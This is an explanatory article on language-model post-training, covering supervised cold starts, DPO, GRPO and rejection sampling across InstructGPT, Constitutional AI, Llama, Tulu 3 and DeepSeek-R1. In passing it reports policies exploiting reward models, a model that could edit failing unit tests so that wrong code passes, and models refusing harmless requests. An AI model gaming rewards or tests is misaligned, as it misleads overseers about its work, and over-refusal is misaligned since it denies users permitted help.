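# Supervised Cold Starts Before Judge-Based Reinforcement Learning in Published Post-Training Recipes

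## How demonstrations and rewards train a model, and what counts as a judge

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. It turns a program that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Most published recipes first train the model on examples of good responses, then adjust it using scores or comparisons of responses. Another model often acts as the judge that provides these scores or comparisons. When the first stage serves to prepare the model for the second, developers call it a *cold start*.

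Developers largely agree on this outline but much less on the reasons for it. They dispute whether the examples must contain the written rules the assistant should follow, whether a supervised start helps or hampers later training, and whether training on a judge's scores yields good behavior on unfamiliar prompts. These disputes all depend on a few details of how the training works.

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To generate text, it draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar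 of 2009. Tulu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

Both models contained the fact, which fits how Lambert, who helped build Tulu 3, describes post-training. He calls it elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the model already has from pretraining. But he expects this to hold mainly for light recipes, because developers now use far more computing power on the later stages than they used to.

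### Learning from demonstrations

A *demonstration* is a prompt paired with a response that the model should learn to reproduce. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability of the tokens in that response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated response, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

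$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in the response, given everything before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so training changes the model most where the demonstration differs from what the model would have written. Lambert points out that this is the pretraining loss with the prompt masked out, so the model is trained to write the answers but not the users' questions.

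The formula can make a given text more likely, but it has no term for bad responses, so it gives the model no information about which other texts to avoid. It also treats the tokens in a decisive step of an argument the same way as those that reflect a habit of style.

Demonstrations can also come from a model. In *rejection sampling*, a developer draws several responses, keeps only the best or the correct ones, and trains on those. When a judge selects the responses, it influences the trained model through the supervised loss alone.

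### Learning from comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. A *reward model* turns such comparisons into a number. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score $r(x, y)$, and its training assumes that the chance of preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

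If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability computed for the response the labeler preferred, averaged over the labeled pairs.

Given a reward model, a developer can look for a *policy* (the model in training, treated as a source of sampled responses) that earns high scores without drifting far from a frozen copy, the reference model. A constant $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. In theory, the exact solution is to multiply the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

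*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned that solution around. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy: it equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss of *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Write $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the change in a response's log-probability since training began. Then

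$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_c) - \Delta_\theta(y_r)]\big)$$

The loss compares how much more likely the chosen and rejected responses have each become since training began, and training widens the gap in favor of the chosen one. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both changes are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy.

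The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected one falling faster, while the probability of texts in neither half of the data rises. The pairs also stay fixed during training, and other models may have written them. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how a policy trained this way generalizes to unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward. Lambert reads the later comparisons as slightly favoring methods that sample responses during training, though many developers still choose DPO because it is simple.

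### Learning from the model's own samples

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the policy writes responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The data are *on-policy*, meaning they come from the current model and include its mistakes.

A raw score is a poor guide to the update, since a 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and dismal on an easy one. The algorithm needs to know how a response compares with what the policy usually achieves on that prompt. This difference is the *advantage*. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, estimates it with an additional learned model, usually about as large as the policy. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and then used for the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), does without the additional model. It draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, collects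 their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and sets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule stops the update from pushing a response further once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, and a penalty again discourages drift from a reference model.

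Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question four times, and only the first and last answers are correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. If all four answers are wrong, or all four are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update except the penalty for drift.

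RL can only strengthen behavior that the policy already produces sometimes. If each sample succeeds with probability $p$, a group of sixteen samples, the size DeepSeek used, contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1 - p)^{16}$.

| Success rate per sample | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 2% |
| 1% | about 15% |
| 20% | about 97% |

Each of DeepSeek's training steps held 32 questions. About five of them would yield any signal at a success rate of 1%, compared with about 31 at 20%. If some demonstrations raise the success rate that much, the same sampling budget yields about six times as many useful groups, which is the basic case for a cold start.

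The arithmetic makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because it assumes the same success rate on every question. An average of 1% could also mean that the policy always solves one question in a hundred and never solves the rest. Then no group would have mixed results, and the policy would learn nothing from RL. The formula also gives rare successes a lot of weight. A single correct answer among sixteen gets an advantage of about +3.9, against −0.26 for each failure, so even a few successes can change the policy.

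Some pretrained models need no demonstrations before RL. Before any post-training, DeepSeek's base model averaged 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. If that rate held evenly across questions, 93% of groups would contain a success, so DeepSeek's researchers could try RL on the base model directly.

When a judge supplies the rewards, a group almost never ties exactly, because most reward models output graded scores. Four poor responses with scores of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 receive the same advantages as the two right and two wrong answers above, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap. A group of failures, which gives no training signal under right-or-wrong rewards, now pushes the model strongly toward the least bad response or toward noise in the judge's scores. A cold start still helps by giving the group a good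 response to reinforce.

### Where the order of stages came from

Training on demonstrations first and rewards second became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. OpenAI reused the same methods for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps.

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote demonstrations of good responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
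2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and these pairs trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. PPO trained the fine-tuned model against that reward model on 31,000 further prompts, with a penalty at each token for departing from the fine-tuned model.

Labelers liked GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt somewhat better, the fine-tuned model better still, and the model after RL best. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter RL model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter RL model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

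Besides being the starting point for reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote most of the responses that the labelers ranked, supplied the starting weights for the reward model, and served as the reference point for the drift penalty. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for sixteen passes over the data, although its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after one. Longer training raised its reward-model score and its human ratings. They picked the final version by reward-model score, so a judge was already involved in the demonstration stage.

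Anthropic published the second precursor, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in the same year. The goal was to train an assistant, without any human labels for harm, to refuse harmful requests and explain why. The team started with a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with nearly any request, and a "constitution" of short written principles.

In the supervised phase, the helpful model answered a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response. The researchers then asked it to criticize its answer using a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses. Each revision demonstration paired the original prompt with a revised answer and left out the principles and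 criticisms.

In the RL phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model* used a principle to pick the better one. Its choices, combined with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model, and RL against that reward model produced the final assistant.

Bai and colleagues use a supervised phase to shift the distribution of responses before RL begins, so that RL needs less exploration and less training in total. The sixteen-sample argument applies here too, because if a model almost never declines a request thoughtfully, there are almost no thoughtful refusals for the judge to prefer.

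The reason is plausible, but the paper's main comparison does little to test it. Crowdworkers rated the final assistant as considerably less harmful than the supervised model. But Anthropic's comparison models, which learned about harm from human labels, also improved, even though they began RL directly from a pretrained model with no supervised phase. The researchers had dropped an earlier preparatory step for those models because the gains from RL were much larger than the step's benefit. Since the two sets of runs differed both in their starting model and in who labeled the harm, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the supervised phase.

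The same order is still in use after both projects. By 2026 several developers had begun to train a set of specialist models, in areas such as mathematics or coding, and merge them into a single student model. The student writes responses, and the relevant specialist corrects its token probabilities. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, find that the specialists still go through SFT and then RL.

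### Judges and verifiers

These projects use very different kinds of scorers. A *judge* is a learned model whose assessment of a response decides what training keeps or reinforces. A *verifier* is a program or fixed rule that checks the response.

| Scorer | What it holds the response against | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Human labeler | Instructions and personal opinion | Neither; often the source of a judge's training data |
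| Trained reward model | Regularities in past comparisons | Judge |
| Model prompted with a specification | A written text in its prompt | Judge |
| Model comparing an answer with a reference | A known correct answer | Judge |
| Test suite | Required behavior on fixed inputs | Verifier |

A reward model learns to imitate the judgments of human labelers, who often disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. These models therefore predicted a labeler's preferences about as well as another labeler would.

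A model prompted with a *specification*, a written text on how the assistant should behave, needs no such training data. A developer can also read and edit the specification, but can't as easily inspect how the model interprets it. The two kinds of judge are often used in sequence. In Constitutional AI, the prompted feedback model labeled the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels gave the reward. DeepSeek built its reward model for helpfulness similarly. It had an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of responses four times, shuffled the order of the responses to cancel any bias toward a position, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

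A model that compares a candidate answer with a reference answer is hard to classify, but it belongs with the judges because it is a learned model whose verdict can depend on how the candidate is worded. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example in which DeepSeek-V3 receives a question, the correct answer and a candidate, and returns either "correct" or "incorrect". The developers used such verdicts to select demonstrations. The output looks like a verifier's, and this is the most tightly constrained kind of judge because the reference leaves far less room for error than a question about helpfulness does.

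Verifiers have limits. A test suite passes a faulty program if none of its tests trigger the fault. Learned models can also help build a verifier. For several thousand programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, discarded those that known correct programs failed, and kept the ones that exposed known faulty programs. The suite was then fixed, and the wording of a response could not affect it. The larger limit is that verifiers cover only some tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because their correctness was hard to determine, and an answer matcher cannot grade a condolence letter. Where a verifier did exist, DeepSeek refused to replace it with a reward model because it had seen policies learn to exploit reward models in long training runs.

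### How closely the four main recipes fit

In a supervised cold start before judge-based RL, the policy first trains on demonstrations, then generates its own samples, which a judge rewards. Of the four best-documented recipes, only deliberative alignment fully fits this description. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents the method as a way to teach reasoning models the text of safety specifications and have them reason about that text before they answer. After the supervised stage, a judge model scores responses against the specification, and this score is the reward, as BlueDot explains.

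DeepSeek-R1 starts with supervised training that its paper calls a cold start, but verifiers supply most of its reward. It uses reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second and final RL stage, so only those steps count as judge-based RL.

Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a judge and RL in separate stages. After SFT, the model is trained with DPO on model-made comparisons. The RL stage that follows takes its reward from verifiers, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

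Meta's Llama 3 fits this pattern least because, according to Lambert and Timbers, it went through six rounds of SFT and DPO with no RL on fresh samples during training. Meta used the reward model earlier in each round to select which sampled responses would become demonstrations.

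## Llama 3: a reward model chooses the demonstrations

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes the post-training recipe for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A reward model picked many of the demonstrations, so it strongly influenced what the models learned, even without RL. The recipe is the clearest example of the view that well-selected demonstrations produce most of the gains in post-training and that comparisons refine the result. Meta has since changed its approach, but this recipe is unusually well documented.

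Meta had used RL a year earlier for Llama 2. Each round of training ran rejection sampling and then PPO, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, according to the newsletter Interconnects. For Llama 3, Meta kept rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO because it wanted a simple procedure and considered RL algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

### One round of training

Meta repeated the same cycle six times. In each round, annotators first talked with the current models and compared two responses at every turn, each from a different model. They rated how much better the preferred response was on a four-level scale, and Meta kept only the pairs in the top two levels. Annotators could also improve the preferred response by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix, so some prompts had three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected.

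Meta then trained a reward model, starting from the pretrained model, on all the preferences it had collected so far. For rejection sampling, it drew 10 to 30 responses to each of the annotators' prompts, usually from the best model of the previous round and sometimes from the model that was best at a particular skill. It then used the reward model to select one response per prompt.

Meta combined the selected responses with synthetic examples for specific skills and a small amount of human-curated material to form the SFT data. It then fine-tuned the pretrained model on this mix, using a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 8,500 to 9,000 steps for the largest models. Meta acknowledged that "supervised" was a slightly odd name for this stage, since models had written many of the target responses.

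DPO followed, also at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. Meta mainly used the newest preference data, because the strongest recent models had written those responses and the pairs were closer to what the policy would now write. At each stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. The resulting models wrote the responses for the next round.

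The two datasets covered different ground.

| Category | Share of comparisons | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.1% |
| Long documents | not listed | 0.1% |

Specialized skills made up a much larger share of the demonstrations than of the comparisons, which were mostly about general conversation. One would expect this split if the model learned skills from demonstrations and refined its answers using comparisons, but the shares of examples don't measure how much it learned from each kind of data.

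### Selection as a hidden reward

Rejection sampling can look like data cleaning, but it pushes the model in much the same direction as a reward. Take a single prompt, and let $u$ be the share of the model's possible responses that the reward model scores below some particular response. To become the demonstration, that response has to turn up in one of $K$ draws, and the other $K-1$ draws all have to score lower. Ignoring ties, selection multiplies the response's probability by

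$$K\,u^{K-1}$$

With ten draws, a response of median quality is about fifty times rarer among the demonstrations than among the model's ordinary samples, and a response near the very top is almost ten times as common. With thirty draws, the median response almost disappears. Selection therefore multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score, as does the exact solution to the RL problem with a drift penalty. SFT on the selected responses trains the model to imitate a similar distribution.

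Rejection sampling differs from RL in three ways. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so the winning margin has no effect. It discards the losing responses, whereas RL makes them less likely. It also always selects a response, so even when all thirty in a batch are wrong, the highest-scoring one becomes a demonstration. In GRPO with a verifier, a group of only wrong answers provides no learning signal.

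Meta partly guarded against this with another filter. It counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score fell in the top quartile, or if a prompted Llama model gave it the maximum rating for qualities such as accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two judges' ratings often differed. Meta kept examples that either judge rated as high quality, because this combination identified the most high-quality examples in an internal test set. However, it also means that an error by either judge can let a bad example through.

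Repeating the selection makes it stronger. If a model learned to reproduce the best of ten responses perfectly, and Meta then took the best of ten from that model with the same reward model, the result would match the best of a hundred from the original. Real training falls well short of this, since imitation is imperfect and Meta retrained the reward model every round. Still, a modest filter can add up to strong optimization over six rounds, and a persistent bias in the reward model would accumulate too. The main protection is collecting new human preferences each round, because annotators then compare the kinds of responses that the latest models write.

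The same cycle makes the demonstrations more on-policy. A contractor's answer may differ from the model's own in vocabulary, length, layout and substance, and SFT trains on all these differences. A response from last round's Llama 3 is close to what the new model could write, so more of the training teaches the model which of its own ways of answering to use. As the models improved, Meta also asked annotators for more complex prompts, which moved the data toward tasks the current model still got wrong.

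Still, the demonstrations were only approximately on-policy. They came from an earlier model and stayed fixed until the next round, whereas RL draws new responses as the policy changes. Each SFT run also began again from the pretrained weights. For coding prompts, Meta drew responses from a code expert, a version of the model with further pretraining on a trillion tokens, mostly code. In later rounds, it also used system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) to steer the tone and format of the samples.

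### Why Meta chose DPO, and what it changed

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. Meta gave no scores for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or how much effort went into tuning PPO. DPO also suited Meta better than it would suit a developer with a fixed dataset, because Meta collected new comparisons every round, which kept the pairs fairly close to what the current policy would write.

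Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. The first was to leave out formatting tokens, such as those that mark who is speaking or where a message ends, in both the chosen and the rejected response. Because these tokens appear in both, the standard loss pushes their probability up in one and down in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict was why models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly.

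The second change added a supervised term on the chosen response $y_c$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + 0.2\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta;\, y_c)$$

The extra term counters DPO's tendency to lower the probability of the chosen response along with the rejected one, and Meta found that it also helped the model keep the desired format. With this term, the comparison stage included some training on demonstrations, and the demonstration stage had already used a judge to choose its examples. The labels "SFT" and "DPO" therefore describe the loss functions better than they describe where the model's behavior came from.

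It is hard to say how much each stage contributed, because Meta's account of post-training gives no scores for a model after SFT alone or for one trained on unselected demonstrations. The best clue comes from Meta's work on long documents. SFT on short examples alone badly damaged the model's ability to handle long texts, and Meta repaired this by making 0.1% of the mix long synthetic examples. DPO on short examples alone did no such damage if the SFT model was already good at long texts, which Meta suspected was because DPO ran for fewer steps. The result fits the idea of DPO as a light refinement, although it measures how much each stage harmed an existing skill rather than how much each one taught.

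### Where the reward model's choice was not enough

Meta did not use the reward model to select demonstrations of tool use, such as calling a search engine or running Python, because it found no gain from rejection sampling there. Annotators instead compared or edited individual messages within a conversation, so they could correct a bad tool call before the model continued from it.

The 8B and 70B models improved a great deal when they trained on code from a larger model. But in early experiments, training the 405B model on its own generated code didn't help and could even make it worse. The 405B model had no stronger model to learn from, and its own output mostly reproduced its existing abilities and mistakes.

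To address this, Meta ran the code. The model wrote a solution and a set of unit tests, and the system checked the solution with a parser, a linter (a program that flags likely errors) and the tests. If anything failed, the model received the error and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta produced roughly a million coding dialogues this way and kept only those that passed every check.

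This is selection by an imperfect verifier. After a failed test, the model could change the test instead of the code, so a passing dialogue could still contain a wrong solution. Even so, execution gave the 405B model information that it couldn't get by rereading its own work. A reward model can play a similar role when no program can check the answer, because it brings in human preferences from outside the policy. This outside information probably matters more than whether the demonstrations are on-policy, though Meta didn't test the two separately.

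A judge that is too strict can also distort the data. For ordinary coding prompts, where responses often mix explanation with fragments that can't run, Meta used earlier Llama 3 models to judge correctness and style, and kept only responses that passed on both. Every response the filter kept may have been better than the average one it removed, but benchmark scores fell because it had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts, for which good responses were rare. Meta recovered the loss by revising responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

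### Safety data and over-refusal

Meta used the same stages for safety training, with different data. It tracked the *violation rate*, the share of responses that broke its safety policies, and the *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the model declined. Either rate is easy to lower at the expense of the other. For example, a model that refuses every request has no violations but also declines every harmless request.

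The demonstrations therefore included two kinds of safety prompts. Adversarial prompts were meant to elicit harmful responses, such as instructions for hacking voting machines. Borderline prompts looked similar but deserved a helpful answer, as in Meta's example of a request for ways to steal the spotlight from a friend who always acts like the main character. Annotators wrote responses according to Meta's guidelines, and Meta mixed these with the general helpfulness data for SFT. It used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas.

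Meta also included both types of prompt in the DPO data. It found that the model learned the distinction best from pairs whose good and bad responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that their numerical representations had little in common. A polite refusal and a detailed harmful answer would be one example.

Meta's closest thing to an ablation is a chart comparing models trained on different SFT mixes of safety and helpfulness data. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety, and the larger model achieved a better balance between violations and false refusals. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. It also adjusted the DPO mix to model size, but did not publish the exact ratios for either stage. Because the experiment varied the data within SFT,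 we can't tell from it whether safety preference pairs improved safety much beyond what safety demonstrations achieved.

Without any external filter, the 405B model had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model, but more false refusals. These figures come from Meta's internal tests, which Meta acknowledged outsiders can't reproduce. Safety behavior in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so Meta had to collect safety data for each one. This suggests that the selected demonstrations and comparisons worked well for cases similar to the examples they covered, but much less reliably for less similar ones.

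### Llama 4 and the return of RL

Nine months later, Meta reversed much of the recipe. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light SFT, then online RL, in which the policy kept producing new responses during training, then light DPO. Meta said that SFT and DPO could constrain the model too much and limit its exploration during RL, which hurt accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

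This could happen because group-based RL learns from differences in reward between samples for the same prompt. If SFT leaves a model solving a problem in nearly the same way every time, its samples will get the same reward and RL will get no signal from that prompt, even if the model had another method before SFT that would have worked. Meta didn't present evidence for this mechanism, and controlled experiments on whether SFT narrows later learning are a separate matter.

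For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta used Llama models as judges to label the supervised data by difficulty, and removed more than half of it as too easy. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training at the time, it removed 95%. Meta had used Llama 3's reward model to choose the best response to each prompt, whereas it used Llama 4's judges mostly to remove easy prompts. It had also used difficulty scores for Llama 3.

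Meta applied the same idea during RL. It alternated between training Maverick and using the updated model to filter for prompts of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it dropped prompts on which every advantage was zero. Meta reported a "step change in performance" from online RL with harder prompts, and said that light SFT followed by large-scale RL brought even larger gains in reasoning and coding for Behemoth. It didn't say what supplied the rewards, so these results can't count as evidence for judges in particular.

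Meta also did not publish a comparison with the old recipe on the same pretrained model. Llama 4 also had a new architecture, more than twice as much pretraining data, and, in Maverick's case, training on Behemoth's predictions. Its benchmark scores also warrant some caution. Fortune (2026) mentions past accusations that Meta had manipulated test results for an earlier model, as well as a former Meta AI executive's denial in April 2025 that the company had trained on test sets.

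The two accounts can both be true. In 2024, Meta singled out instruction following as the area where DPO did better than PPO. In 2025, it singled out reasoning, coding and mathematics as the areas where too much SFT and DPO held the model back. A chat assistant may need little more than careful selection among responses it can already write, while a model working on hard problems benefits from finding solutions that are not in the demonstrations. Llama 4's final DPO stage fits this reading, since Meta used it to fix remaining problems with response quality.

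Meta's next family of models relied more on RL. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports that accuracy rose smoothly as RL continued, including on tasks outside the training set. On the training tasks, the model became more likely to succeed both in a single attempt and at least once in sixteen attempts, which Meta took as a sign that RL hadn't reduced the variety of the model's reasoning. But the announcement doesn't describe any SFT before RL, and *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed, so it's unknown whether Meta cut SFT further for Muse Spark.

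Meta's Muse Glimmer team gave more detail about a smaller model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). To preserve entropy, the variety in the model's possible responses, the team ran SFT for about one pass over each dataset, compared with sixteen for InstructGPT. The final stage was RL with rewards from reward models, verifiers and measures of task success.

Between SFT and RL, the team added *on-policy distillation*, in which Muse Glimmer wrote its own responses and the larger Muse Spark model supplied target probabilities for each token. The team found that this consistently led to better results after RL than going straight from SFT to RL, though it published no figures for the difference. The finding suggests that less supervision before RL is not always better.

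Muse Glimmer's training also used rejection sampling, but many of its demonstrations came from Muse Spark, a larger model that had already been through RL, whereas Llama 3's were the best samples from models trained with SFT and DPO. The team collected responses from several of Muse Spark's RL runs, kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold, and favored the ones from later in training. For safety examples, it used a written constitution to guide rejection sampling and discarded responses that followed a malicious instruction, refused a legitimate task or left the work unfinished. RL then rewarded and penalized the same kinds of behavior directly.

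## Tulu 3 and Olmo 3: a judge ranks responses, and a program gives the reward

For Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, gave each post-training stage its own source of feedback, whereas Meta let one reward model influence nearly everything Llama 3 learned after pretraining. The institute tried to use each source only where it was reliable. Strong models write demonstrations of each skill, a judge ranks responses whose quality no program can check, and a program rewards answers it can verify as correct. The institute also releases its data, code and intermediate models, so outsiders can see how scores changed at every stage.

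*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of this recipe. The team started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which Meta had also turned into its own assistants. The institute followed Tulu 3 with Olmo 3 in late 2025.

### Demonstrations for each skill

The team began with a list of skills: knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety. It chose benchmarks for these skills to guide development, and set aside a second group of benchmarks whose scores it ignored until the models were finished.

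Many prompts came from public datasets, such as WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. To fill the gaps, the team had GPT-4o write new problems from the perspective of about 250,000 invented personas, which kept the problems varied. The team kept existing responses written by a person or a leading model, and usually asked GPT-4o for new ones otherwise. It also removed examples that overlapped with the benchmarks, including 11% of one mathematics dataset.

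To set the proportions of its SFT data, Tulu 3 first trained a separate model for each skill to estimate how high the score could go. It then combined the data and adjusted the mix to improve the skills that lagged. The final mix held 939,344 prompts with responses, and SFT ran for two epochs.

Removing one part of the mix at a time shows fairly directly what the model learned from that part. The table shows the score that changed most in the 8B model after SFT.

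| Data removed | Benchmark | Full mix | Without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| Persona problems | IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 53.6 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 76.2 | 64.1 |
| WildChat | AlpacaEval 2 (a model judges the chat responses) | 12.4 | 7.5 |

Removing the safety examples left most other scores roughly unchanged, so the team could add safety training at this stage without much loss in other skills. The model still scored 74.7 on safety without those examples, perhaps because models that already decline harmful requests wrote many of the remaining demonstrations.

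### GPT-4o ranks the responses

For the comparison stage, the team drew four models at random from a pool and had each answer the same prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response. This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

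In some pairs, Tulu 3's own SFT model wrote one of the two responses. With the same prompts, DPO worked better on average when the dataset included these on-policy responses than when other models wrote all the responses. Adding new prompts also helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not.

The choice of judge made little difference. Five models from OpenAI and Meta labeled the same 10,000 prompts, and the models trained on their labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. This suggests that a cheaper judge could work about as well, but it doesn't show that the labels were right, because the judges may share the same biases.

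The choice of loss mattered more. In an early test, the SFT model averaged 55.7. Standard DPO lowered this to 55.2, and PPO with a reward model reached 55.5 at best. Only a length-normalized version of DPO improved on the starting model, with an average of 57.3. In the notation used earlier for the change in a response's log-probability, its loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\Delta_\theta(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\Delta_\theta(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right)$$

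where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by length gives the average change per token, so a long response can't create a large gap merely by having more tokens. With poor settings, the same loss brought the average down to 46.8. A stage that appears useless may therefore just need different settings.

Lambert and colleagues later compared PPO and DPO more carefully. PPO came close to DPO but used about fourteen times as much machine time. They hadn't tuned the reward model, so PPO might have done better with more work.

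Several other uses of a judge brought little benefit. Rejection sampling, which Meta relied on for Llama 3, gave minimal gains for the compute it required, and publicly available judges were often poor at picking the best response. In *online DPO*, the current policy writes both responses and a reward model compares them. On mathematics problems, this method barely changed scores on GSM8K and lowered them on MATH, a set of competition problems. Preference pairs aimed at mathematics and coding didn't improve those skills either. These results are consistent with judges being unreliable at assessing correctness, although the team didn't explore rejection sampling or online DPO in depth.

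### A reward only for verified answers

The last stage was RLVR, in which a program checks the policy's own responses. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[v(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reference model is the policy at the start of the stage, normally the DPO model. The exact solution to this problem raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so if two correct answers differ only in style, their relative probabilities stay as DPO left them. This makes it plausible that the verifier's reward can improve correctness while leaving style to DPO. In practice, training on this reward can also change style, because every update changes parameters that affect all responses.

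The training set was small, with 7,473 prompts from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program could check. For mathematics prompts, the verifier extracted the final answer from the response and compared it with the known answer. For instructions, it ran a function that checked that type of constraint, such as a required number of paragraphs. Responses that reached the length limit without ending received a penalty of 10.

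The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward. This did worse on GSM8K than the verifier's reward alone and made average scores across all benchmarks noisier. But PPO in the same stage worked best when its value model was initialized from a general reward model.

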